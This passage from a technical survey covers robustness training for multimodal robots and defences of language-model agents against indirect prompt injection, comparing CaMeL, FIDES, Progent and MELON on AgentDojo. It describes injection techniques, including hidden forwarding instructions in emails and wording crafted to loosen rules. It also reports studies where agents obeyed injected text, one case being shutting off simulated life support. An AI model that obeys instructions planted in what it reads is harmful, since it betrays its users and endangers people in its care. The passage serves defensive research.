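A simpler approach is modality dropout, which removes a random input from some training examples so that the network learns to work without it. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, argue that random removal ignores which input the network relies on most. Their method estimates which input is dominant during training and removes that one.

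The estimate comes from attention, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes when the network computes its output. Their robot has three modalities: vision, language and the motor currents, which show how hard the arms are pushing. Let $\bar\alpha_{qk}$ be the attention that part $q$ of the planned action gives to input token $k$, averaged over the network's layers and attention heads. The dependence on modality $m$ is its share of the total,

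$$p_m = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{k \in m} \bar\alpha_{qk}}{\sum_q \sum_k \bar\alpha_{qk}}.$$

At each training step the program finds the modality with the largest $p_m$. In the next step it replaces all of that modality's tokens with zeros in a random share $\rho$ of the examples. This share starts at 0, rises to 0.6 and returns to 0 before training ends. The program also rewards an even spread of attention by subtracting an entropy term from the training loss:

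$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m,$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$. Entropy is highest, at $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, when each modality has a third of the attention. If vision had 95% and the other two shared the rest equally, it would be about 0.23.

Shikada and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as standing a bottle upright and pulling out a plug, and tested each version five times on each task. In the vision-loss setting, the robot had a 10% chance of receiving no input from any camera each time it planned its next movements.

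| Training | Successes, cameras working | Successes, intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout with entropy term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout, no entropy term | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be chance, but five attempts are too few to judge any single task. For example, the targeted version pulled out the plug three times with working cameras and five times with failing ones, though the camera failure is unlikely to have helped. It never closed a zipper, which the ordinary version did in three of five attempts with working cameras. Relying less on vision may have made precise grasps harder, though Shikada and colleagues say their observations do not establish this.

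The version with random dropout also lacked the entropy term, so its poor result does not show that targeting matters. The training record suggests that the entropy term did most of the balancing, because the attention shares for language, vision and motor currents were already 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34 before any dropout began. The share for vision fell to 0.19 during dropout and was back at 0.37 by the end. Dropout may still have helped by giving the robot practice without its cameras, which the ordinary version never had. Separating the two effects would require testing one version with only the entropy term and another with only targeted dropout.

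Missing input is also a much weaker test than false input. A network can learn to ignore a row of zeros because it is easy to recognize. Suppose the haulage firm's assistant follows the highway authority's page whenever there is one and consults its other sources only when the page is missing. It would pass every dropout test, but anyone who could edit the page would still control its answer. To resist that attacker, the assistant must be trained on examples in which the page is present but contains plausible false information.

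### Penalizing sensitivity to swapped inputs

The Multimodal Synergistic Competition Regularizer (MSCR) comes closer to this by using genuine content in the wrong place. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, shuffle one modality among the examples in a training batch, so that a video clip might arrive with the sound from a different clip. They measure how far the shuffle changes the network's prediction:

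$$s_i = \text{JSD}\big(p_{\text{joint}} \,\|\, p_{\text{shuf}\,i}\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If swapping the sound moves a yes-or-no prediction from 90% to 70%, the divergence is 0.03, and if it moves the prediction from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.37. The training loss includes a penalty that approximates the larger of the two sensitivities:

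$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(e^{\tau s_1} + e^{\tau s_2}\big).$$

With $\tau = 10$ and sensitivities of 0.37 and 0.03, about 97% of the penalty's pressure falls on the first input. The penalty acts on the prediction itself, whereas an entropy term rewards an even spread of attention whether or not the attention affects the answer.

Chen and colleagues designed the penalty to improve accuracy, and their main tests measure accuracy and how well the network combines its inputs. On one set of emotion recordings, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 85.1% to 85.9%, and adding a second term, which rewards the network for outperforming its separate inputs, raised it to 86.4%. So discouraging dependence on one input need not make a network less accurate. These accuracy results don't show how the network would fare against an attacker. MSCR nearly switches off the penalty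 for any example that a single input can already classify correctly and confidently, because such examples need little help. That would be a drawback against an attacker, because one input may be enough to decide the answer in those cases.

### What the measures of dependence miss

Each of these methods needs a measure of how much the network depends on an input, and training will reduce the measured dependence whether or not the measure reflects the attacker's real influence.

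Attention is the least direct measure of how much a model depends on an input. A network multiplies each attention weight by a value computed from the token, so an input that gets little attention can still have a large effect. If one input has 90% of the attention and a value of 1, while another has 10% and a value of 50, they contribute 0.9 and 5. Shikada and colleagues note that their own system mixes vision and language before it measures attention, so some of what it counts as dependence on language may come from the cameras.

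Gradients show how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, used them to spread an image classifier's sensitivity over many pixels. They scaled the gradient to a vector $u$ of length 1 and rewarded a large value of $\sum_d |u_d|$. With two inputs, this sum is 1 if the output is sensitive to only one of them and about 1.41 if it is equally sensitive to both. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the current input. Bender and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that a defence can flatten or scramble gradients, which makes harmful changes harder for an attacker to find but doesn't remove them.

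Shuffling tests larger changes but picks them at random. Suppose training replaces the haulage firm's notice about the Mill Lane bridge with one about another bridge. A good assistant ignores the replacement, so the measured sensitivity is close to zero. But an attacker would write a notice about Mill Lane, so the average sensitivity over shuffled notices can be tiny even when the source's influence is 1.

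Searching for the worst change, as Yang, Lin and colleagues did, comes closest to the definition. It still gives only a lower bound on influence, and it needs a limit on the size of the change. Bender and colleagues note that without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole input with an example of something else. The limit makes sense for an attacker who has to keep a picture looking normal, but not for one who owns a web page and can rewrite all of it.

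Mathematical guarantees run into the same limit. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, adjust a trained system as it runs so that its prediction changes less when one input does. They prove that a change of size $\|\epsilon\|$ in the input moves the predicted probabilities by at most

$$l\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma K}{2(1-\gamma)}}\;\|\epsilon\|,$$

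where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $l$ limits how fast the network that reads the input can react. With ten answers, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $l = 1$, this is about $2.24\,\|\epsilon\|$. Two sets of probabilities can never be more than 1.41 apart, so the guarantee becomes empty once the change exceeds 0.63. It is a real bound on small disturbances and no bound at all on content that an attacker can choose freely.

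### When inputs should not count equally

An entropy term pulls all inputs towards equal shares, which is a mistake if some inputs are better than others. In the greenhouse, suppose noise in the indoor unit has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Its error becomes $4(4 + g_2^2)$, which is at least 16, and the controller does best by taking all of its sunlight readings from the roof.

Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, found that combining inputs can make a model worse at using its strongest one. Their system classifies styles of humour from text, sound and video. Text alone identified the style 74.9% of the time. After they combined the three inputs in a network where each attends to the others in the same way, the text part, tested on its own, was right 56.4% of the time. They suggest that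 the text had picked up noise from the weaker inputs. Their remedy passes the strongest input through unchanged and lets the weaker ones draw on it, which protects accuracy but also preserves the strongest input's influence.

The most relevant input can also change from moment to moment. A robot crossing a room needs the camera on its head, while the cameras on its wrists show only the floor. When it reaches into a cupboard, a wrist camera may be the only one that can see the target. Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, therefore match dependence to relevance in a method called Evidence-Gated Regularization. For each moment in the training data, they give each camera a score $E$ between 0 and 1, based mainly on how much of its view the relevant objects fill. The camera with the best view scores 1. They then add two terms to the ordinary training loss:

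$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.2\sum_m w^{\text{inv}}_m \big\|v(o) - v(\tilde o_m)\big\|^2 + 0.1\sum_m w^{\text{suff}}_m \big\|v(o) - v(o_m)\big\|^2.$$

Here $v(o)$ is the network's output when all the sensors work, $\tilde o_m$ is the same moment with sensor $m$ corrupted, and $o_m$ has every sensor except $m$ corrupted. The first term applies to sensors that score below 0.2 and trains the robot to act the same whatever they show. The second applies to sensors that score above 0.5 and trains the robot to act correctly from that sensor alone. (Both terms switch off when no camera sees anything relevant.)

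In 36 simulated object-handling tasks, the ordinary robot succeeded 9.4% of the time when a camera with no useful view was corrupted. Random modality dropout lowered that rate to 6.8%, and the new method raised it to 16.5%. With every sensor working, the rates were 12.5%, 7.5% and 16.4%, respectively. The gains were larger on a real two-armed robot, where the new method raised success from 30% to 85% over 40 attempts with an unfamiliar object in a camera's view. These experiments tested distraction and sensor failure, but none used an image chosen to mislead the robot.

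The first term limits what an attacker could do with an irrelevant sensor, but the second trains the robot to follow a relevant sensor even when all the others are unusable. Although this training helps if the others have failed, it may do harm if an attacker controls the relevant sensor, because the robot has practised acting on that sensor without support from the rest. The training doesn't cover cases where the other sensors are intact and disagree with the relevant one. A training method can therefore help a robot keep working when sensors fail while making it easier for one sensor to control it.

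### Tests on language-model agents

Few researchers appear to have tested this kind of training on language-model agents. The nearest equivalent of dropout is *PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents on more than 50,000 examples of recovering from tool failures such as timeouts and malformed outputs. Most such failures are obvious. An agent has a reason to try something else when a booking tool times out, but not when the tool falsely confirms a booking.

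In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested training against false content. They rewrote agents' web search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor for a question about the current one. Across 14 models, the agent's final answer used the false content 68% of the time. The rate was 56% even on questions that a model could answer correctly without a search.

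They then trained three open models in several ways. One method trained the model to imitate successful examples, including some in which an agent resisted a false search result. Another, direct preference optimization, used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. The third, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Each cell below gives accuracy with true results, then how often the model adopted the false answer, both in percent.

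| Model | Before training | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

Training on preference pairs was the only method that helped all three models, and the largest improvement was 4.7 points. Training by imitation made two models adopt false answers more often, even though the examples showed agents resisting them. A simple instruction did at least as well as training. In a different group of six models, telling the agent to compare search results with what it already knew reduced adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

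This is a harder test than one compromised page among ten. The false answer appeared throughout the search results, so the model often had only its own memory to check them against. A closer counterpart to Kim and Ghosh's training would corrupt one retrieved document at a time, find the one whose corruption did the most damage, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. With ten documents, this would require running the model ten times per training step and generating convincing false text for each document. This approach might still work, but the poor results on whole searches give little reason to assume it would.

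The models may already have some of the information they need to recognise a false input. In a separate test, Yang, Song and colleagues altered the numbers that a code-running tool returned for arithmetic problems. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell altered results from correct ones, scoring at least 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they went on to give the altered number. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with altered results. The models generally adopted the altered numbers less often, but the strongest shift also made all three models less accurate when the tool was right. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model can work out roughly what the answer should be, which it can't do for the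 weight limit of a bridge it has never read about.

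## Stopping tool outputs from choosing the agent's actions

The haulage firm can compare ten web pages to find a bridge's weight limit. But when the Mill Lane depot emails to say where it wants tomorrow's route sheet sent, the firm has no other sources to compare, because only the depot knows the answer. Much of an agent's work with tools also depends on a single source, such as one mailbox, one calendar entry or one reply from a booking system. The agent has to let that source decide something, so the designer has to limit the source's influence to that decision.

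In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. (In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's own message.) Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested that too. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who owns them.

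*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that a stranger typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before inserting anyone's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and models don't reliably tell the two apart, so the paper argues that the separation has to happen outside the model.

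The aim can't be zero influence, since the task requires the email to matter. Let $R_i$ be the set of actions that source $i$ can bring about by changing its own content:

$$R_i(x_{-i}) = \{\, f(a, x_{-i}) : a \text{ is any content source } i \text{ could have} \,\}.$$

If the source has captured the agent, $R_i$ includes everything the agent can do. A designer can try to keep $R_i$ inside a set $P$ of actions that suit the user's request. The worst the agent can then do is the most harmful action in $P$, however persuasive the email is.

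### How well models resist on their own

None of this would be necessary if models reliably ignored instructions in tool outputs. The best models come close when the attacks are fixed in advance. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, using attacks that people submitted to public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

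Attackers do better when they can practise. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic's products add probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, which cut these figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have fallen within 200 tries. The weakness is therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and the average is little comfort to a firm that runs one of them. (These are no longer figures for the company's newest model, since it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records.)

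Results for agents that use a web browser vary even more. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. But by September, at least, Anthropic was generating its browser attacks against an older model and replaying them on newer ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) let the attacker revise each injection up to 64 times against the agent being tested. The original wordings succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven models. After revision, the success rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

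Extra defences around the model have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in 2025, including spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the tool output. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against two filters, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Human attackers had a 100% success rate.

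Attackers succeed less often when they put in less effort. *CounterSteer* (2026) gave attackers six rounds to rewrite their attacks on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% with a newer version of PromptGuard and 16% with training against injections. So these defences make attacks harder, but they don't limit what a successful attack can do.

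*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested an attack set on a small open model and found no clear evidence that the newer PromptGuard filter catches the most effective injections. The attacks it missed succeeded 44% of the time, and the ones it caught would have succeeded 37% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

### Making the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that the model reading the email may be fooled. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a different one reads untrusted text. Suppose a dispatcher at the haulage firm asks the assistant to read the depot's latest email and send tomorrow's route sheet to the address it names. The planning model sees this request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program along these lines:

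```
email   = latest_email(sender="Mill Lane depot")
address = extract(email, "address for the route sheet")
sheet   = find_file("route sheet, tomorrow")
send(to=address, attachment=sheet)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another model, which has no tools, to read the email and return an address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices, the model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and the program has no line that forwards invoices.

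The attacker can still make the extracting model return the wrong address. The unchanged program would then send the route sheet to the attacker. To guard against this, the interpreter tags each value with its source and a list of who may read it. The address is tagged as coming from the email, and the route sheet as coming from the firm's files and readable only by dispatchers and depot staff.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the action against a policy written in advance. The firm's policy might allow `send` only if every recipient is allowed to read the attachment. The depot's usual address passes this check, but if the address is unknown, the assistant stops or asks the dispatcher for approval.

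If the firm has approved eight addresses for route sheets, the email can only affect which of the eight is used or cause a refusal, and those outcomes make up all of $R_i$ for this task. But the dispatcher may have asked the assistant to look in the email because the depot has a new address. The policy has no way to distinguish a real new address from the attacker's, so a person has to approve it in the very case where the email is most useful, and a busy dispatcher may start approving out of habit.

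### Labels, rules and repeated runs

CaMeL has to write the whole plan before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time and controls what the planner sees. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from an untrusted input is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and only people who may read all the inputs may read data derived from them. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read the route sheet, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read the email, only Bob and Cara may read a message based on both.

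Once a simple agent with these labels reads an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, and the policy forbids any important action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model without tools extract information from it. The decision to call a tool then remains trusted even if some of the arguments are not.

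Costa and colleagues describe an example policy that requires the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to be trusted, but allows the text to come from the web. That policy would block the route-sheet task, because the recipient comes from the email. The firm could instead rely on the readers' list, as in the CaMeL example. A readers' list alone does not stop an injected instruction from triggering a message, but it limits who can receive the information.

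When the planner needs to know what an email contains before it can choose the next step, FIDES can restrict the extracting model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. A choice from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice of eight at most 3. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. That is surely right, but the amount of information is a poor measure of harm, because one bit is enough to send a lorry to a closed bridge. Ten yes-or-no answers together can select among 1,024 courses of action.

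Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), limits the agent's tool calls, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. Each rule names a tool and the arguments allowed. For the dispatcher's request, a rule might let the assistant send files from the routes folder to addresses at the depot and block every other message. Ordinary code enforces the rules, and a firm can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it. But Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so it would treat an address the same way whether it came from the firm's records or a forged email.

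A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and, in the default setting, can loosen them when tool results seem to require it. An attacker who can't bypass a rule may therefore try to get the model to change it.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects hijacking as the agent runs instead of restricting the agent in advance. It relies on the fact that a hijacked agent acts on the tool output and no longer depends much on what the user asked. At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The normal run has the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The masked run has only the tool outputs and a neutral prompt that shouldn't require any tools. If both runs make nearly the same tool call, MELON raises an alarm, because the tool output alone was enough to cause the call.

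To compare two calls $c$ and $h$, MELON turns each into a vector $\phi$ and checks whether

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. It compares each call in the normal run with every call the masked run has made so far, because the masked run has no user task to finish first and may follow the injected instruction sooner. A call in the masked run alone does not raise an alarm, since many injections fail to move the agent when it has a real task to do.

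An instruction to forward invoices should produce the same call in both runs, so MELON would catch it. It would probably miss a false address. The normal run would send the route sheet to the attacker, but the masked run doesn't contain the request to send one, so it would have no reason to make the same call. As a detector, MELON doesn't limit what an undetected injection can do. It was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues overcame.

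### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all four systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each of its 629 attack cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as making a payment, and plants an instruction in data the agent will read. Separate checks record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

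In tests with OpenAI's o3 model under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection of the kinds it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. MELON combined with prompt augmentation, a defence that adds text to the prompt, had an attack success rate of 0.32% with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 69% of the users' tasks. These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

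Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with and without its policy checks, which shows more clearly where the security comes from and how it affects task completion. All figures below are for GPT-4o, and the last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed with no attack.

| System | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
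| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks alone stopped every injection, but they cut the average share of tasks completed from the ordinary agent's 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted text as well raised it only to 50%. Part of the remaining gap arose because GPT-4o, an old model, often confused the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. A current model would presumably do better, though it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

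The zeros leave out some injections that AgentDojo counted as successful. It counted three against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them. Across all the systems, they excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. This is fair in a test of whether the policy works, but it may not seem fair to a user who receives a false answer.

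The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A firm doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it has to decide which fields a stranger could write to. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed, and note that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

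### When the attacker knows the rules

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and fixed attacks had also made the 12 broken defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step, to try to get the model writing the rules to permit it. The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran the test three times, with eight user tasks in each of three settings. All figures are percentages.

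| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

(The columns for tasks completed are also from runs under the standard attack.)

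The best evidence for Progent comes from the banking tasks, where successful attacks fell by nine tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many as before, so some of the drop in attacks may have come from Progent blocking useful actions as well as harmful ones. The office tasks don't test the defence, since the agent ignored the injections even without it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

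The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording, meant to look harmless to the rule-writer, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They used one hand-written template and did not search for better wordings, as Nasr and colleagues had. They also did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions the rules already allowed. Progent's developers had found similar attack success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, with their own adaptive attacks and GPT-4o.

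Rules that code enforces should still be more reliable than a model's judgment, because an attacker can eventually fool a model by rewording an email but can't change whether an address is on a list that way. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the list permits, or influence whoever writes the list. Progent's default setting exposes the rule-writer to tool results, so a cautious firm would let the rule-writer tighten the rules during a task but never loosen them.

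### False values and extra work inside permitted actions

If a policy lets an email determine which of eight approved addresses the agent uses, a forged email can make it use the wrong one. Sending the route sheet to a depot that doesn't need it is a nuisance, but the same weakness in a payment system could send one supplier's money to another. The designer can shrink $P$ by approving fewer recipients or capping the amount. The email still determines which action within $P$ the agent takes, and checking whether its contents are true is the same problem as checking a retrieved document for poisoned facts.

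An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. *SecPO* (2026) tested a model trained to resist injections and found that the user's task was also completed in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded. In one case, the user asked an agent to repair a software environment. A line planted in the project's notes described an extra program, which used a weak method of scrambling data, as necessary for the repair. The agent wrote and ran the program, then completed the repair. The user's task itself required writing and running code, so a policy that permitted this could not easily have separated the attacker's job from the user's.

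Text that a person will read is even harder to protect. CaMeL's goals exclude it, and in FIDES an email can make the extracting model return an empty summary, which the planner sends on as instructed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in source documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. The injections succeeded 11% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 56% with GPT-4o and 90% with Qwen2.5-7B. In the browser tests, too, attackers changed the agent's answer far more often than they made it change something else, at rates of 41% and 8% with Sonnet 5 and 81% and 29% with GPT-5.5. Limits on actions therefore cover the part of the problem that the best models already handle best, although a harmful action usually does more harm than a false sentence.

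### When the instructions are in the untrusted data

Some users want the agent to follow instructions in a document. "Read this file and pay the bills as it explains" is a reasonable request, and AgentDojo's banking tasks include several like it. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent finds. FIDES failed many of the banking tasks because reading the file made the agent's context untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment, as intended.

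CaMeL would have trouble with the same request, because the planner can't write the steps without access to them. MELON would probably raise an alarm even if the file is genuine, because the file alone would be enough to prompt the payment in the masked run.

A fixed list of possible steps works for simple cases. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the extracting model may choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. The user has approved all three in advance, so the email can only affect which one is chosen. For open-ended instructions, the remaining option is to ask the user about each important action. The attacker can then try to deceive the user, and people who receive many such requests stop reading them carefully. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

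An agent can also follow a policy and still make a poorly supported decision. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, but showed the amounts and dates. The agent noticed a large amount and changed the password without looking at the descriptions, which were the evidence most likely to explain the payment. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

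### Capture through a channel with authority

All these defences start from a list of what to trust, which usually includes the user's request and the developer's instructions. But a user can paste in text from a stranger, and firms often give authority to other channels, such as a feed of job assignments. An attacker who can write to such a channel doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data, because the agent is supposed to obey what it finds there.

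*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) measured how much difference this authority makes. Each agent ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar habitat, with standing orders to keep four crew members alive. Every four simulated hours it had to read a communications feed, which included the attacker's messages from the seventh reading onward. The attacker couldn't alter sensor readings or operate equipment. The messages argued that keeping the crew alive was not this agent's job, for instance because the habitat was a rehearsal or another station had taken over.

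The feed's text was byte-for-byte identical in every condition, and only the status that the agent's instructions gave it changed. Some instructions described the feed as the agent's own commission, which gave it authority, while others described it as messages from a peer or as unverified text. Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six runs where the feed had authority and in none of the six where it came from a peer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 16 runs with authority, 10 of 20 with a peer and 4 of 17 with unverified text. Both models resisted some or all of the same messages on a less trusted channel, so their capture was mostly due to the authority that the designer had granted the feed.

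Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 never switched anything off, and the GPT-6 models did so in 1 of 33 runs where the feed had authority. Habdank had chosen the messages for their success against earlier models and did not adapt them to the newer ones, so a new attack might succeed more often. The setting was also recognizable as a simulation, and Grok 4.7 often described it as one in its reasoning before the attack began. This didn't prevent the shutdowns, but it makes them weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real habitat.

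A filter for dangerous commands would have helped little, because in 70 of the 90 runs with a shutdown, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment. It had worked out for itself what its supposed new assignment required. Integrity labels would not have helped either, because the feed would have been labeled "trusted".

A limit on the action that holds even for trusted sources could have helped. In the habitat, code outside the model could block any order to set the oxygen unit's power to zero while anyone is aboard, whoever gives it. Where a shutdown is sometimes necessary, the code could require approval through a second channel under separate control. FIDES's labels can support such a rule because an integrity label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data, instead of just marking it as trusted. The code could then check that no one is listed for both the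 order and the approval.

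## Compromised agents in a group of agents

One of the haulage firm's five sources is another firm's routing agent, and so far its report has counted like any other document. But unlike a retrieved document, an agent can respond to what the assistant says. If the assistant mentions that the roadside camera shows a barrier, a compromised agent can reply that the barrier was removed ten minutes ago. The attacker also learns something about the other sources from each question.

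A compromised agent can tell different readers different things, like the traitorous commander in the Byzantine generals problem who orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. It can also pass on whatever compromised it. In Wang and Mannby's tests, a second agent repeated a misled worker agent's error nearly every time.

Signing messages doesn't by itself stop a compromised agent from misleading other agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a compliance agent that reads a tool response telling it to approve all requests. It sends its approval to the coordinating agent, which passes it on without checking it again. A signature on that approval would be genuine, because the compliance agent did send it. The paper reports that signing messages and tracking their provenance together cut successful injections between agents by 91% in a six-agent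 system. Provenance can help because it shows that the approval came from a tool response, but the receiving agent still needs a rule for handling such approvals.

### Averaging after discarding the extremes

Suppose the greenhouse has five bays, each with its own controller, and the controllers must agree on one temperature without a central program to collect the readings. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a standard rule for this. Each controller discards the $F$ largest and $F$ smallest values it receives from its neighbours and averages the rest with its own. $F$ is the largest number of compromised neighbours that any uncompromised controller could have. The controllers then repeat the step with their new values.

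Suppose $F = 1$ and four honest controllers start at 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. A fifth, compromised controller sends 1000 to two of them and −1000 to the other two.

| Own value | Values received | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21, 22, 23, 1000 | 20, 22, 23 | 21.7 |
| 21 | 20, 22, 23, 1000 | 21, 22, 23 | 22.0 |
| 22 | −1000, 20, 21, 23 | 20, 21, 22 | 21.0 |
| 23 | −1000, 20, 21, 22 | 20, 21, 23 | 21.3 |

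After one round, the honest values lie within 1 degree of each other instead of 3. They can never leave the range they started in. A false value above every honest one could survive the discarding only if $F$ others at least as high were discarded first, which would require $F+1$ compromised neighbours.

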